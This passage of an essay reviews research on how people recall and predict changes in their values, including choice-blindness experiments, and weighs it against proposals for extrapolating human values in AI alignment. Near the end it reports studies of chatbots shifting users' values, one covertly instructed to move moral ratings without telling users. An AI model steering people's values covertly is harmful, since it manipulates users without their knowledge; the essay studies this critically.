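*We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes two studies in which Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared how Americans and Japanese see their past and future selves. The first used existing data on about 5,000 middle-aged people, who rated their life satisfaction, family relationships, work, health and finances at the time, ten years earlier and as they expected them to be ten years later. In life satisfaction, family relationships and work, both groups recalled more change over the past decade than they expected over the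 next, but the gap was wider among the Americans.

The second study, of just over 1,600 people, found a similar difference for personality. Americans tended to rate their past selves worse than their present ones, while Japanese participants thought their past and present personalities were much alike. In the first study, the Japanese participants had tended to rate their past more favorably than their present.

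Americans with higher self-esteem recalled more change. People who felt they knew themselves well expected less change, and this feeling was more common among the Americans. Haas and Omura suggest that Americans like to believe they have grown and also that they now know who they are. If so, the first motive leads them to exaggerate how much they have changed, and the second leads them to expect less change in the future. But Young notes that the research didn't measure how much anyone actually changed, so it can't show whether the recollections or the predictions are wrong.

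The result for self-knowledge complicates asking people whether they would disown their extrapolated values. Those who are surest that they know themselves will probably be the most confident that they wouldn't change, but this evidence doesn't show that they are better at predicting whether they will.

### How stable adults' values are

If adults' values hardly change over ten years, people who expect little change are right, regardless of how much they remember changing in the past. Panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, can show whether values are this stable if they separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

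*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analyzes answers to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Most are about attitudes, such as those toward abortion or working women, and some are about behavior, such as going to church. Each person answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

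The method depends on how well the first two answers predict the third. If people change their minds for good, the second answer should be the better guide, and the first should add nothing. If people have settled views and merely wobble around them, both answers are equally good evidence of the view underneath. Kiley and Vaisey estimate

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer],

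where α is a constant, β shows how consistently people answer, and φ shows how much more the second answer counts than the first. A φ of 0.5 means that changes don't last, and a φ of 1 means that they do.

Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the 183 questions, or about 40 percent, there was no evidence of lasting change. There was more lasting change than usual on whether a woman should be able to have an abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer to that question the second time. If none of them had changed their minds for good, about half would still have given the new answer the third time, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey subtract the half they expected by chance and conclude that about 18 people made a lasting change.

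That is probably an underestimate, because anyone who changed for good doesn't belong to the group that splits in half. If 37 people changed for good and the other 220 split evenly, 147 would keep the new answer. Even so, that is less than 2 percent of the sample.

Kiley and Vaisey's data cover four years rather than ten, and they acknowledge limits in their method. Measurement error looks the same as a passing change, so it pulls φ towards 0.5. The constant would absorb any shift that moved everyone equally. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer panels and reached a different conclusion. A model that allowed each person a gradual lasting change fitted 297 of 428 measures best, and one with settled views fitted 112 best.

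The two sets of findings are closer than they look. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the average change in Lersch's data was only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. They argue that because almost everyone changes a little, researchers should stop asking whether adults change and ask how much of the difference between people is explained by change. Across 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, they found that change usually explains little of the difference.

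Studies of values in the narrower sense find that adults keep changing, but slowly. Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 from 2008 to 2019 and found that their values kept changing until late adulthood. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found the same in two German panels, though values changed more slowly than earlier in life. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values and attitudes were both fairly stable and changed gradually, and that values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse.

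Age also seems to make people less materialistic and less purely self-interested, according to *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*. Over three years, how people ranked relative to one another on values was nearly as stable as how they ranked on personality traits. So people who expect their values to improve may be right about the direction, at least by common standards, and wrong mainly about the speed.

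The newest figures come from Wright and colleagues, who combined eight panels with 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands and traced the average level of 32 characteristics from age 15 to 90. The importance of religion, the closest thing to a value on the list, changed the least in total. Its yearly rises and falls added up to 0.97 standard deviations, and it was only 0.35 higher at 90 than at 15. The total for conscientiousness, a personality trait, was 1.91. These are averages, though, so one person's conversion can cancel out another's loss of faith.

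Together, the panels suggest that people who expect their values to change little over the next decade are often roughly right, and that the wide gap for values in 2013 came at least partly from the reports of people looking back. Younger adults are the main exception. Kiley and Vaisey found that lasting change in some views, such as whether most people can be trusted, disappeared after age 30. Molouki and colleagues' participants were 22, an age when predictions should be hardest.

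How much people change also depends on the topic. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, in a period when politicians and the public were debating gay marriage and many people reconsidered their views. Sustained study seems to have a smaller effect. Edelmann and colleagues cite an estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts people's moral relativism by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with people who have no college degree. They also found less lasting change among American college graduates than among other adults.

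Panel studies track how people change in ordinary life, mostly in response to the facts and arguments they happen to meet. Extrapolation would expose them to far more. A forty-year-old could correctly predict that she'll hold the same values at fifty and still have little idea what she would value if she learned everything relevant to those values.

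## How people see their changed views afterwards

A woman of forty may be certain that she would never give up her religion. Over the next ten years she may learn things that lead her to give it up, and at fifty she may feel that her new outlook is entirely her own. Defenders of extrapolation will side with her fifty-year-old self because she knows more by then. Yudkowsky's medium distance relies on the same kind of hindsight.

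If a woman approves at fifty of how her views have changed, she may have recognized an outlook that suits her. But people may also come to see almost any view as their own once they hold it, in which case she would have approved of whatever she ended up with. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what someone thought beforehand, and ideally to compare views the person actually reached with views that someone else planted.

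### Misremembering an earlier belief

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American psychology students how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). They invited back only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read a text of about 1,900 words on the research, randomly assigned to argue for or against spanking, so about half read a case against their own view. The students then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. A second experiment, with 117 students, followed nearly the same procedure.

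In the table, 1 means the student holds their original view most firmly, 5 means they are unsure, and numbers above 5 mean they have switched to the opposite view.

| Experiment | Text the student read | First rating | Rating after reading | First rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 1 | Opposed their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 2 | Supported their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
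| 2 | Opposed their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

Students who read the opposing text shifted their answers by almost 1.8 points, but their memory of their first answer also shifted by 1.3 points, so they noticed only about a quarter of the change.

Some of that error would have appeared without any persuasion, because Wolfe and Williams picked students for their extreme answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Students who read a text supporting their own view also recalled their first answers as milder than they were, by 0.42 points in both experiments. Subtracting this baseline leaves an error of about 0.9 points, which is still large.

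Students who understood the text better, recognizing more of its sentences or listing more of its evidence, were no better at remembering what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an old opinion from whatever is on their minds now. They also discuss the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people start from their present attitude and ask whether that sort of attitude changes. This might explain why people looking back over ten years readily recall that their values have changed, while these students assumed that they had thought much the same about spanking two months earlier.

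The experiments are a limited model of extrapolation. Whether spanking works is a factual question, and Wolfe and Williams chose it partly because few of the students had children, so they were unlikely to be committed to an answer. The average student who read the opposing text also ended up near 4, still slightly on the original side. It would be a big step to conclude from these results that a woman could forget how devout she had been.

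Wolfe and Williams describe an older experiment, by Goethals and Reckman (1973), that is closer to a question of values. High school students discussed busing children to achieve racial integration. Each group was made up of students who agreed with one another and one person secretly working with the researchers, who argued hard for the other side. The students' attitudes shifted towards that person's, and they remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually said. Wolfe and Williams also report that Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, found the same bias in people's memories of their political opinions. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite Markus among those who found that political positions aren't stable over time, so people had real changes to overlook.

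These errors cast some doubt on the finding by Bench and colleagues that people see good changes in themselves as discoveries. If a woman's memory of her old opinion has drifted towards her new one, she will feel that she half agreed all along, and the new opinion will seem like something she discovered.

### Defending answers they never gave

People often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps what they chose for what they rejected, and will even give reasons for the choice they didn't make. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and others first showed it in a 2005 study that asked people which of two faces they found more attractive.

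Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested choice blindness on moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated statements of general principle, and the others rated statements about current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

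Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page, exposing the opposite statements printed underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that email surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explained them. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter first restated each position ("so you do agree that…").

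Participants corrected 47 percent of the reversed answers, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

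People caught reversals of general principles about as often as reversals of topical issues (44 and 50 percent). Those who described their moral opinions as strong caught no more reversals than others did. People were more likely to catch a reversal if their original answer had been emphatic, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale, where a 1 had in effect become a 9.

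In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people during Sweden's 2010 election campaign how they intended to vote and where they stood on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of the participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favored the other coalition and stuck it over the first. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92 percent accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

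When participants whose answers had been altered marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimeter line, they had moved an average of 16 millimeters towards the false total. A group whose answers were not altered moved 2 millimeters towards the true total. Ten percent of the participants with altered answers switched from one side to the other, and 19 percent went from having a preference to being undecided. Hall and colleagues' headline figure of 48 percent open to a change of coalition also includes people who were undecided from the start.

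### A week after the switch

Those participants learned about the trick within minutes, so the experiments couldn't show whether the changed views would last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week before revealing it. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University rated 12 political proposals on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two answers to the other side of the scale. Some participants only had to confirm the answers they saw, and others also had to give reasons for them. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

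Participants caught 48 percent of the switches. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side from their original ones.

| Answers | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, and the participant accepted the switch | 73% | 41% |
| Switched, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not switched | 11% | 12% |

The first row overstates the effect somewhat, because participants had felt less confident about the answers they left uncorrected (56 out of 100, against 70 for those they corrected), and some of these would probably have drifted anyway. Comparing all switched answers with all unswitched ones avoids this problem, because the software chose at random which to switch. In that comparison, the effect on attitudes was about 13 points within minutes and about 5 points a week later.

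Among people who accepted a switch, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further in the first few minutes than those who only confirmed it, because they had persuaded themselves of the view. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also considers such invented reasons an important part of why attitudes shift. But the results may not apply to every kind of preference. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people came to prefer options they had been wrongly told they chose. Strandberg and colleagues note, however, that this effect on preferences for faces was gone a week later.

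### Reflecting on feedback about oneself

Idealizing theories rely on reflection, which also affects how people see themselves. *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports six studies of how people respond to feedback that contradicts their self-image. Brotzeller first published the studies with two colleagues in 2025.

In five studies, a total of 2,422 people rated themselves on something such as general knowledge, a healthy lifestyle or the ability to guess weights. They then took a test or filled in a questionnaire, saw their score and rated themselves again. People who said they had thought more about the feedback changed their self-ratings more. Each extra point on a 0-to-5 reflection scale went with 0.15 points more change, out of a possible 8. The link was stronger when the score was worse than people expected (0.22) than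 when it was better (0.07).

People who are unsure of themselves might both reflect more and change more, so the sixth study directly varied how much people reflected. Its 1,149 participants did ten puzzles and learned after each whether they had solved it. Half then spent a few minutes answering questions about their ability and their thoughts and feelings, while the others memorized word lists to keep them from reflecting. Self-ratings changed by an average of 0.76 points on a six-point scale after reflection and 0.64 after the word lists, a small difference (about 0.17 standard deviations). The study had no third group given neither task, so it can't show whether the questions increased the change or the word lists reduced it.

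Reflection seems to help people absorb what they are told about themselves, whether or not it is right. When the score they are given is accurate, reflecting on it can correct an inflated opinion of themselves. But in one of the first five studies the researchers had made up the scores, and the link between reflection and change hardly varied across the five.

These studies mostly concern abilities, and it is much easier to show with a test that someone is bad at guessing weights than that they have the wrong values. People may also resist more when the subject matters to their identity. In the study of healthy living, participants rated the topic as quite relevant to their identity, and those who rated it most relevant changed least.

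### How much later acceptance is worth

Accepting a set of values afterwards is good evidence that they are one's own only if people would usually reject values that aren't. Choice-blindness experiments allow a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is for single answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, for example, participants accepted 53 percent of the reversed answers. If an answer is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, and people always accept their genuine answers, the chance that an accepted answer is genuine is 1 / (1 + 0.53), or about 65 percent. This is up from 50 percent before they accepted it.

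The table shows the same calculation for the political surveys, including two from outside Sweden, *Depolarizing American voters* and *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (from Argentina).

| Experiment | Switches people caught | Chance that an accepted answer is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral views | 47% | 65% |
| Hall and colleagues, Swedish election | 22% | 56% |
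| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | 48% | 66% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, first experiment | 12% | 53% |
| *Depolarizing American voters*, second experiment | 41% | 63% |
| *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* | 40% | 63% |

The woman's comfort with her outlook at fifty is therefore only weak evidence that it was hers in any sense she would have understood at forty, and it is no evidence that the outlook was foreign to her. If she disowned the outlook even after coming to hold it, that would be much stronger evidence that it wasn't hers, since people presumably seldom disown what is really theirs.

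The evidence partly supports the reply that people accept switches only when they barely hold the view in question. Participants were more likely to notice a switch when they had given the original answer confidently, and in the first Argentine experiment, nobody who began with a preferred presidential candidate gave up that preference. About half of the Swedes whose voting intention did not change mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Political loyalties seem much harder to change than opinions on the gasoline tax.

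But weak opinions can't explain everything, because people also failed to defend many emphatic moral answers. In the Swedish election study, people who said they were politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at catching switches. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 11 percent of switches at the time when the choice was highly relevant to them and about 10 percent when it wasn't. The moral survey paper adds that if only views that survive the trick are real, half of its participants' answers on the most visible moral issues in Sweden would not count as views.

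The reply is also less reassuring for extrapolation than it first seems. An extrapolated person would have views on many questions that the actual person has never considered. The hunter-gatherer Fred, for example, has never thought about writing code for a benevolent machine, but his extrapolated self would have views on it. Fred has at most a weak view on such questions now, so he would probably accept whatever he came to think.

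Participants may also have accepted the switched answers more because they trusted the form than because they recognized the views as their own. *Depolarizing American voters* offers this as a possible reason why people caught so few switches in its first experiment, which used a paper form. Paper forms don't normally change by themselves, so to reject the answers, people would have had to believe that they had made several large mistakes. The second experiment used a computer, which made the procedure less like a magic trick, and people know that computers malfunction. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, at least on its own, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. If people were inferring their views from the form, they hadn't looked inward and found the switched view. But the woman of fifty may be doing something similar when she notices what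 she now believes and concludes that it must be who she is.

A defender of extrapolation can fairly point out that these participants were tricked, whereas an extrapolated person would have learned only true things. The quality of that learning is a good reason to trust the new values, but the person's feeling that the values are their own adds little to it.

Both answers may also have been the participants' own. Hall and colleagues suggest that the moral survey may have revealed flexibility that is otherwise hard to see, since many of these issues have serious arguments on both sides. Someone who can argue sincerely for either position might recognize both as her own, in which case recognition would do little to distinguish a value from competing ones.

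People's judgments beforehand aren't reliable either, because they don't know what they would learn and often expect to change very little. A record made in advance would help with both problems. If the woman had written down at forty why she believed, and at fifty could read those reasons, understand their appeal and still prefer her new outlook, her acceptance would count for more than if she simply felt that she had always thought this way.

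## Whether people would recognize extrapolated versions of their values

Nobody can show the woman of forty what she would value if she knew everything relevant, so nobody can ask her whether she recognizes those values. Studies of smaller changes suggest how she might respond, but the inference takes several steps, and some have much better support than others.

### From small changes to large ones

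The best-supported claim is that people feel they would still be themselves after an improvement, but much less so after a decline. In the first study by Molouki and Bartels, an unspecified change disturbed people almost as much as a decline. So someone told only that her values would be different will probably react as if this were bad news.

People use their present values to decide what counts as an improvement. For example, liberals and conservatives saw the true self emerging in opposite changes. Someone considering her extrapolated values before she holds them has only her present values to judge them by. She will probably see them as her own if she approves of them and disown them if she doesn't.

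This step is weaker because most of the evidence for it comes from judgments about strangers. Molouki and Bartels asked people about themselves but let them imagine any improvement they liked, so no participant had to consider a specific new value that they disliked.

People mostly expect their moral traits to stay the same, so almost any large change in their values would surprise them. But an unexpected improvement disturbed people only a little more than no change at all, so surprise alone seems to do little harm when the change is for the better. An unexpected decline disturbed them far more. Surprise may make a decline worse, since people minded expected declines much less, but the things they expected to lose were often memories, which matter less to them than morals.

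These findings suggest that people will recognize extrapolated values as their own mainly when they already see them as improvements, whether or not they expected to adopt them. But the studies didn't test how large an improvement can be before people stop seeing it as their own. Someone who imagines becoming more generous probably pictures giving more to charity rather than giving away her house.

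All these findings rest on group averages from people who imagined a change rather than going through one. Individuals also differed so much that a prediction about any one person could easily be wrong. On the scale from 0 to 100, ratings for an unexpected improvement averaged 25.9, with a standard deviation of 27.7. With that average, the standard deviation could be at most about 25 if everyone had answered 50 or less, so some people must have rated even an improvement above the midpoint. By the same reasoning, some must have rated an unexpected decline below it.

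### A cook who sees nothing wrong with eating meat

Helen eats meat and sees nothing wrong with it. Suppose she would conclude that eating meat is wrong if she learned everything about farms and the minds of animals and reflected on it without error. Many people would dispute this, but the example only needs a large change that she doesn't expect. Her idealized advisor could truthfully describe this shift to her as growth, a mere change or a loss. The table matches each description with the nearest averages from Molouki and Bartels, where a higher score means people would feel less like themselves.

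| Description | Nearest averages (0 to 100) | Helen's likely response beforehand | Her likely response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 26 to 27 | Accepts the new view as hers, if she agrees that it is growth | Says that she always cared about animals |
| Mere change | 44 for all characteristics, 63 for moral ones | Suspects that something has gone wrong | Says that it was an improvement |
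| Loss | 50 for all characteristics, 72 for those people expect to keep | Says that this woman isn't her | Admits the cost but keeps the view |

If the advisor presents the change as growth, he might say that Helen would extend to lambs the compassion she already feels for her dog. When researchers asked people how they could become more moral, the most common answer was to become more compassionate, so this may appeal to her. But if she thinks that people who worry about lambs are sentimental, she will see the change as a decline in her good sense, even if the advisor calls it growth.

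If the advisor says only that Helen would take a different view of meat, she has to guess why. The average of 63 for moral traits may overstate her alarm, because the ethics of eating meat is controversial, and Heiphetz and colleagues' participants thought controversial moral beliefs were less central to a person than widely shared ones. The advisor could explain that she would change her mind because she knew more. That would probably help, but the study can't show how much.

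He could also tell her that she would never again enjoy the meal her grandmother taught her to cook, and that she would sit at the table thinking her brothers were doing something cruel. Helen values her family and its customs, so she would probably say she could never become so cold. But he could have described the same change as compassion for lambs. Her answer beforehand depends partly on his wording, much as people's interest in pills for fundamental traits depended on the advertising tagline.

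Now suppose that Helen has changed and condemns eating meat. She would judge the change by her new values, so she would probably call it growth even if he had warned her of a loss. She may also misremember how untroubled she used to be, as the students who read about spanking did, and conclude that she always had doubts. She could still miss those Sundays without changing her mind about lamb. These predictions are less certain than those about her response before the change, because Molouki and Bartels didn't ask anyone to look back on a change.

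*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal about how AI systems should treat people whose preferences change, sides with the later Helen. It measures what it calls reflective endorsement as

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T),

where τ is the course that events took, θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, and D is how far the person, judging by those preferences, supports what happened. On this definition, Helen's objections at 45 no longer count once she has changed her mind. The result also depends on when someone asks. If she goes back to eating lamb at 70, she may reject at that age what she endorsed at 60.

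The advisor would probably give Helen his reasons as well as his conclusion. If they persuaded her within an afternoon, Yudkowsky would say the new view was at "short distance" and let her friends act on it. If she listened and still disagreed, he would want them to respect her answer, even if ten years of study would have changed her mind.

### The hopeful reading

An optimistic reading of this evidence is that people will recognize their extrapolated values as part of who they always were. People tend to see good changes in themselves as discoveries, and they think their own true selves are very good. Molouki and Bartels also discuss a theory of Newman and Knobe's that would support this conclusion. It distinguishes a "Lockean" essence, made up of properties that a thing can't lose, from a "Platonic" one, made up of the values that it embodies. If Helen's essence is goodness in the Platonic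 sense, she could change enormously and become more herself.

But the evidence for this covers changes that people already consider good. Tom, the proud racist, wouldn't see a belief in equality as part of who he always was, although readers of his story might. Even welcome changes can feel foreign. People who expected a characteristic to get worse found an improvement as disturbing as the decline.

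The hopeful reading also relies too much on what people say afterwards. Helen may sincerely report at 60 that she always cared about animals, but participants in the choice-blindness experiments also sincerely defended opinions that an experimenter had planted. Her report would show that she is comfortable with her view, but it wouldn't show that the view was in some sense already hers at 45.

### The gloomy reading

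The opposite conclusion is that people will disown whatever their present values condemn. The nobleman who asked his wife to treat his older self as a corruption illustrates this, and the finding that people's politics affect their judgments about the true self also supports it.

This reading assumes that a person's values don't conflict. Helen's love of family customs counts against giving up lamb, but her compassion counts in favor, and she holds both now. Fred likewise has both his hatred and his belief that hatred never justifies killing. People can therefore condemn something in themselves by values they already have, and an extrapolated value may just resolve a conflict among those values.

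People can also think a value is bad and still see it as part of who someone is. Lee and Feldman's participants traced slightly more than half of the bad changes they read about to the true self, and Tobia's participants mostly agreed that Phineas was still Phineas after he turned cruel. Even the average of 50 for decline is only the middle of the scale. Helen could think that her later self is wrong about lamb and still see her as Helen.

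Most people would probably accept some of their extrapolated values and reject others. But these values come as a set, which makes it harder to say whether someone recognizes them. Helen might be delighted that her later self is calmer and more generous to strangers, but appalled that this later self won't eat with her brothers. Studies that test one change at a time can't show which reaction would prevail.

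### Judging values that other people call wiser

No study seems to have shown people their own extrapolated values, and nobody knows how to work out what those are. The nearest test of wiser values is in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They objected to Yudkowsky's proposal because, in their view, it treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to guess. Their alternative for training language models on human values was Moral Graph Elicitation, an early experiment that used GPT-4 to interview people.

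They recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. The interviewer asked what a good answer should take into account, and what the participant had paid attention to when making similar choices. It then summarized the participant's value on a "values card", which the participant could correct.

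GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moved from one participant's value to another's. In one about parenting, someone who wants to instill discipline realizes that the real aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that kind of situation. They ended up with 85 values and 100 links between them.

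Finally, participants saw their own value placed between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. Eighty-nine percent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same result as 89 percent of people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim. A person can think the vote was fair, or that her value belongs somewhere in the middle, without adopting the value above it, and adopting that value would not necessarily mean she saw it as her own.

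The stories also presented every change as growth. The researchers count a value as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered or balances it with other concerns. They excluded "shifts in focus", in which a person simply comes to care about something else, and told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Participants were therefore in Helen's position when her advisor talks about compassion, and nobody described the change to them as a loss.

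One published interview shows how much the description matters. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder. She then recalled that in college she once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but said she had since "matured in my faith and changed my mind about being prochoice". She sees this change as growth, while a supporter of abortion rights might well call it a loss. The change might have surprised her younger self.

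Her card, "Religious Adherence", said that the chatbot should help users follow their religious beliefs. She approved of this only for fellow Christians, because she thought other religions were false and didn't want to encourage them. Other participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" to be a wiser value. It emphasizes a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience, and it isn't obvious that she would see it as a wiser version of her value.

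Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add wiser values to the network and that people could check each addition, approving the extrapolation one step at a time. This assumes that if a second value is wiser than the first, and a third is wiser than the second, the third is also wiser than the first. They think this holds for at least one step and say it needs more testing. Helen might agree to each of twenty small steps and still recoil from the last value if she saw it beside the one she started with.

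### Talking to a simulated future self

*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) studied 344 people aged 18 to 30, some of whom talked to an AI character that played them at 60. This group answered questions about their lives and their hopes for the future, saw a photograph of themselves that software had aged, and chatted with the character, which ran on GPT-3.5, for 10 to 30 minutes. The other groups answered the same questions without the chat, chatted with an ordinary assistant, or did neither. Everyone rated their connection to their future self before and afterwards on seven-point scales.

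| Group | Participants | Change in felt similarity to future self | Change in self-continuity overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with future self | 73 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Questions about their lives only | 76 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Chat with ordinary assistant | 103 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 92 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The difference in felt similarity between the first two groups is medium (*d* is about 0.47). Users also said that their future self lived a different life but seemed to have values and beliefs consistent with their own. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the conversation may counter the end of history illusion by showing people that their core identity can survive large changes in the details of their lives.

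But the researchers designed the character to share each user's values. They built it from the user's own goals and had it point out similarities between its past and the user's present. If Helen had tried the system, her future self would probably still have roasted lamb. The system also isn't much of a remedy for the end of history illusion, since a future self with the same values could make people expect even less change.

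In a follow-up with a similar system, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, assigned 92 people to a future self that used text, voice or an animated avatar, or to a neutral voice chatbot. All three future selves strengthened people's self-continuity compared with the neutral chatbot, and none was reliably better than the others. The more persuasive people found the conversation, the more their self-continuity rose (a correlation of 0.39). This could mean that a persuasive character makes people feel connected to their future self, or that people who already feel connected find the character persuasive. In the first case, Helen's response to her later self would depend partly on how persuasive that self was.

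In *Letters from Future Self* (2025), an AI wrote to young adults as their future selves to help them think about careers. Some said that the letters described situations they couldn't have imagined alone, and that this brought them closer to their future selves. This supports the explanation that people expect so little change because they find it hard to picture.

In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Participants then talked for about seven to ten minutes with one or more avatars of themselves thirty years older, each presented as having chosen one of the options. A control group only thought the decision over.

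Participants who met only one future self moved towards that self's choice more often than the control group did (18.4 percent against 8.1 for the first option, and 15.4 against 5.3 for the second). The summary calls this effect significant, but neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. People who met both selves were clearly more likely to change their minds (34.2 percent against 10.8).

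The last group also met a self who had taken a third path, which the AI invented to fit the person's stated goals and values. Eight of the 40 people in this group chose it, while only one of the 37 people in the control group chose an option other than their original two. As in the case of Dave, who is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, a person may gladly take up an advisor's suggestion that they hadn't considered. But the AI chose the third path to suit values the person already had, and it gave every avatar a life that had turned out well.

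Meeting avatars of their future selves changed what some people chose, but their sense of self-continuity rose only about as much as it did in the control group, through ordinary reflection. So a person may follow a future self's advice without feeling very close to that self, and feeling close to it won't necessarily lead them to follow the advice.

### Machines that describe or move people's values

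A machine would need to know what people value now before it could extrapolate their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, then judged its account of their values in a two-hour interview. They also filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The AI predicted their answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

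Participants objected when the AI read too much into what they said, missed a cultural nuance or fell back on a stereotype. When it answered questions on their behalf, they were most likely to accept the answers if these matched their views in strength as well as content. Helen might likewise accept that she would come to care about lambs, but not that she would care so fervently. An AI that underestimated her attachment to tradition would base its extrapolation on an inaccurate picture of her current values.

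In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped build AI agents of their own preferences and pointed out when the agents misrepresented them. The agents were unreliable, yet all the participants supported using them in future research, and some didn't ask to be notified when researchers did so. People can apparently notice errors about their present values and still trust the system too much. Errors in an extrapolation would be harder to notice, because people have no memory of holding the extrapolated values.

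Talking to an AI can also change what people value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes discussing a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a thinking partner. A control group read a fixed list of considerations written by the same models and couldn't reply. The conversations temporarily moved people's priorities towards values that concern their own interests. The models presented both sides and left the choice to the user, so the conversations were closer to reflection with a knowledgeable advisor than to persuasion. Extrapolation is supposed to bring out what a person would value on reflection, but that may depend on whom they reflect with.

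*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports on conversations in which a chatbot did try to persuade people. People rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, then discussed it with the chatbot for about five minutes. The chatbot had instructions to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without telling the person. As with the students' ratings of spanking, some drift towards the middle would happen even without persuasion.

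If Helen had rated the slaughter of a lamb at 2, this chatbot would have steered her towards condemning it, and if she had rated it at 8, towards excusing it. It was meant to make her final rating "more justified and more reflective" in either case. This weakens the gloomy reading, because people's present values can change while they are still considering whether to disown the new ones. But it doesn't support the hopeful reading, since Helen might feel she had thought the matter through whichever way the chatbot pushed her.

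*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI models and sets criteria for when a model has distorted someone's values. The criteria exclude "genuine moral learning", in which a user thinks a new view over and feels that it authentically represents their values, even if their position has changed. They also exclude conversations that help people discover values they already held. By these criteria, if Helen talks to a chatbot, gives up lamb and feels that the new view is truly hers, she has learned something. If she later regrets the view as a foreign value the chatbot gave her, the case can count as distortion. The difference depends largely on how she feels afterwards, but people can also feel that a planted opinion is truly their own.

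## Whether a person's recognition is the right test

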